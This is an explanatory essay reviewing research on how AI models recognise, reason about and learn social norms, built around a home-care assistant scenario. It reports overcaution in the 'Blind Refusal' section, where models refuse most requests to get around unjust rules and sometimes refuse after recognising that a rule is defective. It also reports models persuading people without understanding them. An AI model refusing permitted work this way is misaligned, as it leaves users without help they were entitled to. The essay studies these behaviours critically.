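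People chose both the right action and the right justification 92.4% of the time. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 53.7%, followed by o4-mini with 50.0% and GPT-4.1 with 49.8%. GPT-4o scored 39.8% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 36.0%. Always choosing the same option would have scored 25.3%. Rezaei and colleagues examined the models' written reasoning on 100 questions and attributed more than 70% of the errors to misjudging the norms and less than 25% to misperceiving the scene.

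Lazar admires this benchmark but objects to its multiple-choice format, which assumes that each scene has one right answer. When his group inspected the data, they found a lot of ambiguity. The way Rezaei and colleagues built the test helps explain why people still scored 92%. Two people checked every question, and the researchers settled any disagreements themselves, so the answers were ones that people could agree on. They also used language models to remove questions answerable without the video, which made the remaining set harder for models in particular. The gap between people and models is probably real but smaller than 39 points. All the models tested date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

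Norms also affect what people mean. Suppose someone in a shared kitchen asks, "Can you pass me a mug?" when one clean mug and two with leftover coffee are within reach. She almost certainly wants the clean one, but if she is washing up after a party, she wants the dirty ones. Her words are the same in both cases, so the listener has to use a norm about clean mugs to work out which she means.

Abrams and colleagues tested this with 9,000 written scenes based on seven norms and two conflicts between norms. One conflict is between clearing up a hazard and cleaning something dirty. The table shows how often (in per cent) four of the twelve models picked the expected object.

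| Model | Scene in words | Plus a formal description | Plus a list of the norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 57.0 | 59.6 | 99.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 42.6 | 51.4 | 93.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 44.8 | 45.1 | 80.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.5 | 46.6 | 75.5 |

Describing the scene in logical notation made little difference on average, but listing the norms raised the average score across the twelve models from about 44% to 71%. Abrams and colleagues conclude that models lack knowledge of such norms but can follow them once someone states them.

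The human data make this less certain. The 9,000 scenes are variations on 51 originals. The researchers showed the originals to people and kept only those where the expected object got the most votes or tied for the most. Even on these, the published rates imply that people chose the expected object alone in only about half of their answers and included it along with other objects in another third. The eleven models tested got between 39% and 69% right on the same 51 scenes without any list of norms. The comparison is rough because people could tick several objects, but it gives no clear sign that the models did worse. A list of the norms behind the answer key shows a model which reading the researchers had in mind, and people might have improved with the list too.

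A robot that is unsure which mug someone wants can also ask. The test excluded this option to measure what a model can infer from the scene alone.

### What someone believes, and what follows from it

Reading a situation also takes theory of mind. The standard test is about false belief. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. Where will Sally look when she comes back? To answer correctly, you have to keep track of what Sally thinks as well as where the marble is.

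Language models may have already learned the answers to such tests, because the stories and their answers appear in many textbooks and papers. The psychologist Michal Kosinski therefore wrote new stories, and reported in 2024 that GPT-4 solved 75% of them, about as many as six-year-old children do. But a new story can still follow the old pattern. In 2023 Tomer Ullman took a similar story, about a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and made the bag transparent. The character could now see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still answered that the character believed the bag held chocolate. It seems to have recognised the type of story and given the usual answer.

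Ullman's result shows that one old model relied on the pattern. Newer models may well pass his variants, but passing another set of written variants would not remove the doubt, because researchers publish their tests and later models train on them. Tests that require a model to use its answer are more informative, because giving the usual answer to a familiar story is not enough to pass them.

*SimpleToM* (2024), by Yuling Gu and colleagues, tests language models with very short stories. In one, the crisps in a supermarket can are mouldy, and Mary picks up the can and walks to the till. The questions are whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the can or report it, and, once the model is told that she paid, whether that was reasonable. GPT-4o answered about 96% of the questions about knowledge correctly, but only about half of those about behaviour and about 15% of those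 about whether the behaviour was reasonable. The last figure is far below chance, so the model must have judged people as if they had the information it had been given. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers, scored about 84% on behaviour and 60% on whether it was reasonable.

If the daughter gives her father grapefruit juice without knowing that it interacts with his medicine, an assistant with this weakness could correctly state that she didn't know but still tell her she had been careless.

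Jared Moore and colleagues tested a more demanding use of theory of mind in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025). In their game, a persuader has to get a target to choose a particular one of three proposals by deciding which facts to reveal. The target knows only some of the facts and cares more about some outcomes than others, so revealing everything can lead it to choose a different proposal. In one version, the persuader can see what the target knows and wants; in the other, it has to ask.

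Imagine that the assistant wants the father to see his doctor at the clinic instead of phoning her or waiting a week. If he mainly wants to avoid repeating his story to a stranger, the useful fact is that his own doctor is there on Tuesday. If he worries about the journey, it is that a neighbour has offered to drive. The assistant can't choose well until it has asked what bothers him. (Hiding the length of the journey might also work, but it would break the honesty rules that developers publish.)

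The target in the experiment was a simple program that always chose the best proposal given its information and preferences. o1-preview did better than people when persuaders could see both, but people did better by 11 percentage points when persuaders had to ask for them. Moore and colleagues suggest that people ask about preferences because they have a working understanding of what motivates others, whereas the model could plan well only once it had the information.

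A follow-up, *LLMs Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), again found that language models did badly with the program as the target when they had to discover what it knew and wanted. When human targets replaced the program, the models outperformed human persuaders in every condition, including when the researchers measured changes in the targets' real beliefs. So success with people is poor evidence that a model understands the person it is talking to. A model can persuade people by producing many plausible claims, as the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues also suggest.

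### Why knowing a norm is not enough

Someone can know that it's rude to discuss a man's illness in front of guests and still do it because she didn't notice the guests. To apply a norm, an agent has to notice that the situation calls for it, decide whether an exception applies, weigh the norm against others, draw the right conclusions and act on them. The tests of formal inference showed that models are unreliable at drawing the right conclusions.

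The questions in the American survey, like short written moral cases, identify the sensitive issue for the model. The home-care assistant has to recognise for itself, while composing an ordinary reply to "How is he?", that the tablets are a sensitive subject. Nobody will ask it to rate, from 0 to 9, how appropriate it is to mention them.

It also helps to know what will happen if someone breaks a norm. Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Right and Wrong*, a paper whose authors include Bicchieri, point out that earlier alignment work concentrated on what is acceptable. They want models to anticipate who will enforce a norm and how, which can range from public shame to prison. The father and the daughter may agree that the assistant shouldn't gossip. But he might respond to a breach by switching it off, and she might respond by thanking it. (Some norms leave no trace in text at all,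 and the next section discusses how a system could learn those.)

### Refusing to help with bad rules

A model can go wrong at the last step even when it has reasoned well about a norm. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, studied what happens when people ask for help getting around a rule that doesn't deserve obedience. They distinguish four kinds of reason for disobeying:

- The body that made the rule has no authority to do so.
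- The rule itself is unjust, arbitrary or obsolete.
- The rule is sound but someone is applying it unfairly, for instance retroactively.
- The rule is sound and fairly applied, but this person has a compelling reason to break it.

Gemini 3 Pro wrote 1,290 requests involving 19 types of authority, from governments and armies to landlords and families. One comes from a journalist under authoritarian censorship. For comparison, some requests were about getting around fair rules. Automated checks removed cases where a reasonable person could defend the rule. GPT-5.4 then classified the answers from 18 model versions in seven families, and it agreed closely with two human reviewers on whether an answer helped or refused.

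The models refused 75.4% of the requests to evade rules that didn't deserve obedience. They refused nearly 96% of the requests to evade fair rules, so they did distinguish somewhat between the two. GPT-5.4 helped the least. Its five versions helped with only 8% to 11% of the justified requests, and letting the model reason first made no difference. Grok 4 helped the most, with 58%, but it also helped with a third of the requests to evade fair rules, so it was mostly just more permissive. Claude and Gemini distinguished best between the two kinds of request, though no model helped often with justified requests and rarely with the others.

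Reasoning about whether the rule deserved obedience appeared in 57.5% of the answers to justified requests and in more than half of the refusals. Human reviewers found that the judge overcounted such reasoning, so the true share is probably lower. Still, many models apparently discussed what was wrong with a rule and then declined to help. Pattison and colleagues take this as evidence that the models' capacity for normative reasoning doesn't control their refusals. In Lazar's terms, these models show some analytical competence but lack practical competence.

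Some of the refusals are easier to defend than the headline figure suggests. The study counts an answer as a refusal if it leaves the user unable to do what she asked about, even if it offers sympathy and other options. Suppose a hospital ward allows only spouses to visit, and a widower's daughter asks how to slip past the front desk. A model that advises her to ask the ward manager for an exception counts as refusing, though this may be the better advice.

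A safety filter also flagged 57.4% of the justified requests as requiring knowledge that is dangerous in itself, such as how to breach computer security. That figure is hard to reconcile with Lazar's essay, which describes the cases as free of any prospect of harm. Models refused 59.6% of the remaining requests, which is a better estimate of how often they refuse without a good reason.

Models also get only the user's side. The researchers made sure a careful reader could tell from each request that the rule was defective, but real users leave things out. A tenant who says his landlord changed the rules retroactively may not mention the notice he ignored. A person who got such a request from a stranger would also be cautious, and might ask a question before helping. The possibility of missing facts is a reason to check them or to make advice conditional on them, but not to treat every rule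 as binding.

Pattison and colleagues are most concerned about the effect of people taking such problems to models instead of public forums. Forums keep an archive of advice on dealing with absurd rules, and a private conversation in which a model refuses to help adds nothing to it.

### Lazar's case for the models

Lazar co-wrote this critical study, yet he argues in his essay that models are much closer to moral competence than most people believe. He attributes blind refusal to the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, rather than to a lack of ability. The GPT-5.4 results fit this, since extra reasoning should have helped if the problem were a failure to understand. He blames OpenAI's Model Spec in particular for making its models too deferential to authority. His explanation is plausible, but the study compared finished models without varying their training, so it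 can't confirm the cause.

He also notes that this progress is recent. When he began working on the subject in 2019, even minimal moral competence in a machine seemed to him a hopeless goal, and he thought most technical work on machine ethics was a waste of time. He now thinks the best models probably reason about moral questions better than the median person.

Lazar's evidence comes from his group's experiments. In one, models listed the morally relevant features of 1,000 short written cases, first in a clean version and then with distracting material added. The two lists largely matched, although the distractions completely confused a very small model. This shows that the models are stable, but the first list served as the standard for the second, so a model that overlooked the same feature both times would still pass. Lazar's claim that models do better than people at this task has weaker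 support. In an earlier study that included people, judges preferred the models' answers at least as often as the people's, but the study covered only twelve cases, which he concedes was too few.

For the benchmark MoReBench, philosophers wrote detailed criteria for a good analysis of each moral case, and the best models met only 60% to 70% of them by weight. Lazar points out that nobody knows how a person would score. His group therefore had models write their own criteria, which matched the philosophers' by up to 89%. Some of the philosophers' criteria were also ambiguous, and the models' scores rose when his group clarified them.

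This is a good argument against reading 65% as a failing grade, but it is weaker evidence that models match experts, because listing what a good analysis should contain is easier than producing one. An assistant might write an excellent checklist for handling the daughter's call and then leave out half of it during the call. Lazar expects that further training could close this gap.

Lazar is more cautious about coherence, meaning whether a model's judgements fit together across many cases. His group wrote series of seven statements, each describing a better version of the same outcome, and had models choose between these and unrelated statements. A coherent model should choose the better versions more often. The best models scored between 70% and 80%, compared with 10% for a model without assistant training. They were less coherent on statements that resembled nothing in that training. Lazar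 suspects, but has not yet tested, that an assistant's character stays consistent only in cases similar to those it was trained on. If he is right, a model's good answers to familiar dilemmas would be a poor guide to what it will do when a family brings it an unusual one.

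## Can a system learn the norms of a group it has just joined?

Suppose that in the father's family nobody talks about illness at the table until someone has poured the tea. No survey covers this rule, and no relative has written it down. If the assistant reminds him about his tablets too early, everyone goes quiet, and the assistant has only that silence to learn from. To do better at the next meal, it would need normative competence in Hadfield's sense, the ability to learn norms from sanctions.

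### Why members punish the same things

Hadfield's idea of competence rests on a model that she and Weingast published in 2012. Unlike most theories of norms, which focus on why people comply, the model focuses on why people punish and why they all punish the same behaviour, because even a selfish person will avoid what others reliably punish. A norm in the model is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by acting differently as long as everyone else carries on as before.

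The paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute restates the model and stresses third-party punishment, which is punishment by people the violation did not harm. It can be as mild as mockery or a refusal to cooperate, but it still has some downside for the punisher, even if only a little awkwardness. It is an open question why ordinary people do this. They may have an innate taste for it, or they may fear that others will punish them for letting a violation pass. Hadfield and Weingast suggest that people also punish to show others that they still support the group's order, which helps keep it from collapsing.

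People who are willing to punish also need to agree on what to punish. If the daughter goes quiet when someone mentions illness before tea, while her brother frowns at anyone who avoids the subject, their disapproval cancels out and no norm forms. The group needs a shared classification of behaviour as acceptable or punishable. Hadfield and Weingast call the source of it a classification institution, which can be a court, a legislature or simply custom. In small bands of hunter-gatherers, people classify conduct by discussing it and making fun of offenders. As a group grows, its members meet more unfamiliar behaviour and disagree about it more, so they come to want an authority to settle such questions.

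Such an authority can coordinate punishment only if its rulings are, among other things, stable, general, clear and neutral. Legal philosophers list much the same qualities as parts of the rule of law. In the model, these qualities matter because people won't act on a ruling unless they expect others to act on it too. A group with a trusted authority can also change one rule without casting doubt on the others, as when a legislature makes seat belts compulsory. A family that relies on custom has no such procedure for changing a rule, and a newcomer has no set procedure for finding out whether the rule about tea still holds.

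### Rules with no obvious purpose

In the model, the punished behaviour need not be harmful. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, ask why groups enforce so many rules that seem pointless. They call a rule important if one person's compliance directly benefits someone else, as with a speed limit, and silly if compliance has no direct material effect on anyone else, as with a dress code. A group may care intensely about a rule that is silly in this sense.

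Their main example is arrow-making among the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers and keep the arrows warm in smoke. On nine hunting trips that ethnographers recorded, the men carried 402 arrows, used nine, and shot most of the game with a shotgun. One man makes much longer arrows with bright feathers. The others mock him, and he is the only man who does not socialise with the rest of the village. A robot that learned which steps make an arrow fly would leave out the smoke and the dark feathers, and so break the group's norms.

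Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built a simulation to test whether silly rules could benefit a group as a whole. Each interaction involves a potential rule-breaker, a victim and a bystander. Some members always punish violations when they are bystanders, and the rest never do. Punishers give up a small amount of payoff to show that they are punishers, and the rule-breaker complies only if the bystander is one. Under an important rule, the victim gains 1 if the bystander is a punisher and loses 1 otherwise. Under a silly rule, the victim's payoff does not change in either case.

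If θ is the share of punishers in the group, a victim under an important rule has an expected payoff of θ − (1 − θ) = 2θ − 1, ignoring the cost of signalling. Membership is therefore worthwhile only if more than half the group are punishers. Nobody knows θ, so members estimate it from the bystanders they have met and leave if staying no longer seems worthwhile.

Silly rules give group members more bystanders to observe. Suppose a member's experience is equivalent to seeing 30 punishers and 20 non-punishers. She estimates θ, the share of punishers, at 60%, and one more non-punisher lowers this only to 30/51, or 59%. After an upheaval, her past experience may count for only 1.2 punishers and 0.8 non-punishers. Her estimate is still 60%, but a single non-punisher now lowers it to 1.2/3, or 40%, and she may leave a group that was good for her. If nine in ten interactions are about silly rules,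 most of her new evidence comes from encounters in which she had little to lose. The simulation adds these encounters to the important ones.

The researchers simulated 1,000 groups of 100 members for each combination of settings. When members were already confident about θ, silly rules only reduced their payoffs, and groups with many of them shrank or collapsed more often as signalling reduced payoffs further. When members had lost confidence but θ was still 60%, silly rules helped if signalling reduced payoffs only slightly. About 75% of the groups in which silly rules governed nine in ten interactions survived for 250 time steps, with 50 members on average. The surviving groups with few silly rules had first lost most of their members. When θ had in fact fallen to 40%, groups with many silly rules collapsed faster. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues count this as an advantage too, since the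 members were better off leaving. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) extends the idea to agents that learn by trial and error.

These results depend on the simulation's assumption that anyone who punishes violations of silly rules also punishes violations of important ones, which may not be true in real groups. A relative who objects to talk of illness before tea might do nothing if she saw someone bullying the father. If people who enforce silly rules don't also enforce important ones, the silly rules would give others false reassurance.

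The distinction between important and silly rules is still useful for a newcomer. Important rules tend to differ between groups only for a reason, while silly rules can differ for none, so an assistant that moves to another household should expect the rule about tea to change and the rule against theft to stay. It should also give important rules more weight. If the father has chest pain before anyone has poured the tea, the assistant should speak up.

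Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave open what happens to a group when many of its members are machines. If the machines ignore silly rules, people have fewer chances to see whether others still enforce any rules. If the machines enforce silly rules mechanically, people learn nothing from it, because a machine would keep enforcing them after people had stopped caring.

### Payoffs or precedents

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, agree that norms are often arbitrary and that sanctions maintain them, but they disagree with Hadfield and Weingast about how people decide what to do. Hadfield and Weingast's agents compare gains and losses, while Leibo and colleagues model each person as having something like a language model in the brain, which completes patterns. In their model, a person asks what kind of situation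 this is, what kind of person she is, and what such a person does in such a situation.

In this theory, people act on precedent rather than payoffs. If a person's memories of one greeting were replaced with memories of another, she would become more likely to use the new one. Sanctions work by conveying information rather than by penalizing people. If someone remarks to a friend that the prime minister behaved inappropriately, the prime minister never hears it and so isn't punished, but the friend's idea of how prime ministers should behave may change. A behaviour is normative if a widespread convention of approval or disapproval encourages it.

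| | Hadfield and Weingast | Leibo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What people go by | expected payoffs | precedents |
| What a sanction does | makes the behaviour costly | shows everyone who hears of it what the group approves |
| Why pointless norms last | they show whether enforcement still works (the 2018 paper's addition) | history, entrenched power and their value as signals |
| Where preferences come from | the researcher specifies them | experience and culture |

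Leibo and colleagues claim that their theory explains the same facts more simply, because nobody has to assign each person a numerical payoff for each outcome. But the theory isn't obviously simpler, since it replaces a handful of payoffs with a trained network that has billions of adjustable values. A network that has learned from a whole culture could also reproduce almost any pattern of behaviour after the fact. Leibo and colleagues do offer two testable conjectures, that populations tend to keep their established norms and that newcomers adopt existing norms by observing sanctions.

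Both theories fit groups of strangers better than families. Leibo and colleagues use "norm" only for standards that hold among large numbers of people who mostly don't know one another. An earlier paper on the same theory, *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), says that what is appropriate among family and friends depends on their history together, and that one person can do a lot to change it. The rule about tea may end as soon as the father says he'd rather hear about his tablets straight away. An assistant at home can also ask what is appropriate, which a stranger in a crowd often can't do.

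### Forty-eight invented norms

A model that behaves properly in a familiar setting may only be repeating what it read in training. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using 48 norms unlikely to appear in any training text. One requires every message to include a lightning-bolt emoji, another requires the word "true" exactly twice, and a third replaces "a" with the invented word "velmish". The sanction is also harder to interpret than the red X that marks offenders in NormGym.

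The experiment works as follows.

1. Three models discuss 50 difficult multiple-choice questions from a benchmark called MMLU-Pro. Two established members, both copies of GPT-5 nano, know the norm and follow it. The newcomer is Gemma 3 4B, a small model that does worse on the questions alone and gains from hearing the others' reasoning.
2. At first the newcomer only watches the other two. As the questions go on, it takes part more and more often.
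3. When its latest message satisfies the norm, it receives the others' answers and reasoning. When the message doesn't, each of them replies "No response."

In the baseline, the newcomer only kept a record of its last ten discussions. Its accuracy never rose above 30%, far below its accuracy when the others shared their reasoning unconditionally. Using a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet, as the newcomer barely improved how well it followed the norms.

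Wynn and colleagues then added a "normative module", in which another model edits the newcomer's draft before it goes out. They tried four designs.

- Direct Edit shows the editing model past conversations and asks it to make the draft consistent with them. It never puts the norm into words.
- Infer + Edit first describes the norm in a sentence or two, then edits the draft to fit the description.
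- Contrastive compares the members' own messages with newcomer messages that met silence, and looks for the difference.
- Theory of Mind estimates what each member believes the norm to be and how strongly that member enforces it, records what is still uncertain, and revises its guess after every discussion.

All four designs helped, but not reliably. Direct Edit did best, satisfying the norm 61% of the time on average. The choice of editing model mattered at least as much as the design. Across designs, Gemma 4 31B averaged 69%, while Qwen3 8B and GPT-5 nano averaged 36% and 35%. Infer + Edit was the most sensitive to the model, at 63% with Gemma 4 but 12% with GPT-5 nano and 6% with Qwen3, presumably because a wrong description spoils every edit based on it.

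| What the norm required | Average success in per cent |
|---|---|
| Inserting a symbol, emoji or fixed phrase | 61 |
| Inserting an invented word, or placing one at the start or end | about 45 |
| Using a word at least a given number of times | 42 |
| Controlling the whole message, such as its length | 32 |
| Replacing an ordinary word with an invented one | 30 |
| Meeting an exact count | 17 |

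The low scores at the bottom of the table combine failures to learn a rule with failures to carry it out, since a model that knows it must use "true" exactly twice can still miscount. Better evidence that the models had not grasped the rules comes from comparing two norms that differ only in the nonsense word required at the start of a message. With Direct Edit, Qwen3 opened its messages with "gramblix" 62% of the time when the norm required it, but with "zorbax" only 1.6% of the time.

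Estimating how each member saw the newcomer barely improved the Theory of Mind module's success rate. In a separate test on six norms with Qwen3, the rate rose from 20.0% without these estimates to 21.1% with them, but each update needed 40% more calls to the model. Infer + Edit succeeded 2.1% of the time on the same norms.

### Copying the quirks

The most important experiment gave the established members individual habits as well as the shared norm. For example, one member might always include a star, but nobody objected when others left it out. A careful newcomer could tell this habit from a norm, because a member who never uses the star still gets answers. Children often copy pointless actions too, apparently because they take them for norms. But in a 2016 experiment by Stefanie Keupp and colleagues, preschoolers copied such actions less when copying had a downside.

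The better a system followed the norm, the more often it also copied quirks, and many systems copied quirks more often than they followed the norm. Contrastive and Theory of Mind, which use the sanctions, copied quirks somewhat less often. But in one run where the norm was to include a lightning bolt, the Theory of Mind module inferred that every message needed a lightning bolt, a star, the word "side" and the word "velmish". In another run, Contrastive missed the required star and inferred that the rule was to include "velmish".

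Wynn and colleagues then set up a test in which copying the group's habits would use up limited space. They capped replies at 200 words, told the models about the cap, and gave the established members long-winded habits such as opening with a sonnet. With Gemma 4 as editor, accuracy and norm-following both fell by more than 50%, whichever module it used. Wynn and colleagues conclude that the models imitate without working out which behaviour the group enforces.

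The experiments support a weaker version of that conclusion. The comparison unfairly favoured quirks, because copying any one of several counted, while there was only one norm to follow. One quirk was using the word "side", which can appear in a message by chance. In the condition where the habits used up many words, the habits were also new, and sonnets make the conversations harder to learn from. Repeating the experiment with the same sonnets but no word limit would show how much of the decline came from a failure to save words.

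The prompts also explain part of the results. The baseline newcomer was encouraged to restart a stalled discussion, but its instructions did not mention a norm, while three of the four modules were first told that a hidden norm or criterion existed. The baseline therefore failed partly because it had no instruction to look for a norm. Direct Edit was instructed to match the patterns in past conversations, so copying a quirk was a reasonable way to follow the instruction. A third of the norms require a symbol or emoji, but the prompt for Contrastive's final edit required plain text without special characters, which may explain some of the norms it never followed. These objections apply least to the Theory of Mind results, because its prompt told the model to look for what every established member did, and it still included habits that belonged to one member.

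The setting is also narrow. The newcomer is a small model, all the questions come from one benchmark, and every norm is about wording. The members sanction every violation, always in the same way, and never make mistakes. A family is less consistent. Relatives go quiet because they are tired, and they forgive a guest what they would not forgive one another. That should make a family's norms harder to learn, although people also explain themselves and answer questions, which the members in this experiment never do. Some details of the data also need clearing up. The appendix gives the success rate for including a check mark as 79% in its text and 55% in its table, and the table lists about 70 norms instead of 48.

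Wynn and colleagues suggest that a better learner would try to determine whether the group would have punished a message without a particular feature. An assistant could test this by leaving the feature out once and watching the reaction. The test does little harm when the feature is a star, but it would be a bad way to find out whether the father minds his daughter hearing about his tablets, because it would mean telling her about them.

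### Norms among models

*Reading the Room* supplied the norm. In a 2025 study, Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli showed that models can also settle on a convention without being given one. They repeatedly paired models from a larger population and had each pair choose names from a list, rewarding matches and penalising mismatches. Each model remembered only its own recent rounds, yet the whole population came to use one name. Populations also favoured some names even when single models showed no preference, and a committed minority could overturn an established convention.

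These are conventions, not social norms in Bicchieri's sense, but the results about bias and minorities still matter for mixed groups. Testing one model alone would not have revealed the preference that a population of its copies developed. Leibo and colleagues cite an experiment by Damon Centola and colleagues in which a group of people switched to a minority's convention once the minority made up about 25% of the group. Many copies of one assistant with the same habit could act as such a minority without anyone having decided that they should.

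CRSEC, a system that Siyue Ren and colleagues presented in 2024, covers the whole life cycle of a norm. Some agents in a simulated town start as norm entrepreneurs, who propose standards of behaviour and store them as explicit sentences. Other agents hear about these standards in conversation or infer them from what they observe, decide whether to accept them, and plan their days accordingly. Ren and colleagues report that conflicts in the town declined. The agents were language models whose training data already included such norms, so the result is stronger evidence that CRSEC can spread norms than that it can invent them.

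Agents may agree on a norm but be unable to enforce it if nobody can tell when someone has broken it. *Grounded Normative Rule Generation with Structured Search* (Kong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a system that drafts rules for settings such as a restaurant, though it includes no agents that would follow them. A language model asked for an attendance rule may write a fluent policy that relies on staff testimony or a tracking system when the restaurant only keeps a check-in log.

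One method represents a rule in five parts: whom it covers, what triggers it, what it requires, what counts as evidence, and what happens next. The program collects candidates for each part from templates, a description of the setting, its records and a language model. It then changes parts over 200 steps, mostly keeping changes that make the rule fit the records better, and turns the result into prose only at the end.

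On 88 test goals, a language model that graded the rules gave this method 81.0%, compared with 68.8% for rules that a model wrote directly. An automatic check of whether the parts fitted the available records passed 51% of the method's rules and none of the directly written ones, though the method's search penalises rules that fail such checks. Without the language model's suggestions, 77% passed. The suggestions made the rules read better but less likely to be enforceable. Three human annotators found a smaller version of the same trade-off on 48 tasks. They judged 75% of the full method's rules workable, compared with 81% of those produced without the suggestions, but preferred the full method overall. An incorrect description of the setting lowered quality by almost ten points.

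For the father's family, the method would rule out "tell us if he seems low", unless the assistant keeps some record of his mood, and would favour "tell us if nobody has opened the pill box for two days". The relatives could then check whether the assistant had followed the rule. But the method favours norms about things that leave a record, and the easiest way to make more norms enforceable is to record more of his life. Kong and colleagues treat the records as given, but the father might want a say in what they contain.

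### Trained in or learned on the spot

Researchers disagree about how far to rely on norms that a model learns before it meets anyone. The paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that no process of collecting values and fixing them in a model, however democratic, can keep up with changing norms, because people remake them through everyday decisions about what to tolerate. It favors keeping such training but not relying on it alone. The evidence on cultural differences supports this position, since models that predicted American norms well did poorly at predicting how norms vary between societies.

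*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points to an approach between the two, training a model's judgement instead of giving it fixed rules. It notes that a constitution that favours judgement should in principle cope better with new circumstances. However, judgement alone would not reveal the rule about tea, because the assistant would still need to notice the silence.

Leibo and colleagues point out that training a norm into a model's weights secures the behaviour far more robustly than an instruction in the prompt. They see a parallel in people. Someone who feels she ought to give money to the distant poor may talk herself out of it by remembering that richer people give nothing. Habits absorbed through long repetition resist this kind of reasoning, but they resist good arguments just as much. Trained norms share this resistance, which is useful for a prohibition on helping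 to build weapons but poorly suited to household manners, because the people who live there should be able to change them by saying so.

A system that learns norms on the spot can learn harmful ones, and this danger grows as systems get better at learning. Hadfield and Weingast's model of how a group sustains a norm applies equally well to a norm of fairness and a norm of covering up abuse. Leibo and colleagues include norms with harmful consequences among the facts that any theory has to explain. If their conjecture about newcomers is right, a newcomer to a cruel group will tend to become cruel. The distinction between silly and important rules doesn't separate good norms from harmful ones. A rule that makes one caste serve another counts as important by the 2018 definition, because compliance benefits the people who are served.

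Hadfield and colleagues rely on institutions to deal with this problem. A democratic order lets its members challenge and replace whoever decides what counts as wrong, and they want AI systems to take part in that process. This is a reasonable answer for a country with working courts and elections, but many groups an assistant joins, such as families and workplaces, have no comparable institutions.

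An assistant could combine the two kinds of learning by considering how a norm affects people's interests. If complying harms nobody, as with the tea, the assistant can simply do as the family does. If it affects someone's interests, the assistant can treat sanctions as evidence of what people expect but still ask for reasons before it complies. This requires recognising whom the norm disadvantages, which sanctions can obscure. Suppose the relatives go quiet whenever the father talks about his own treatment, and become friendly again when the assistant turns to them. An assistant that learned well from sanctions would gradually stop consulting him. It would have identified the family's norm correctly, and the father might not object, because he learned the same norm years ago.
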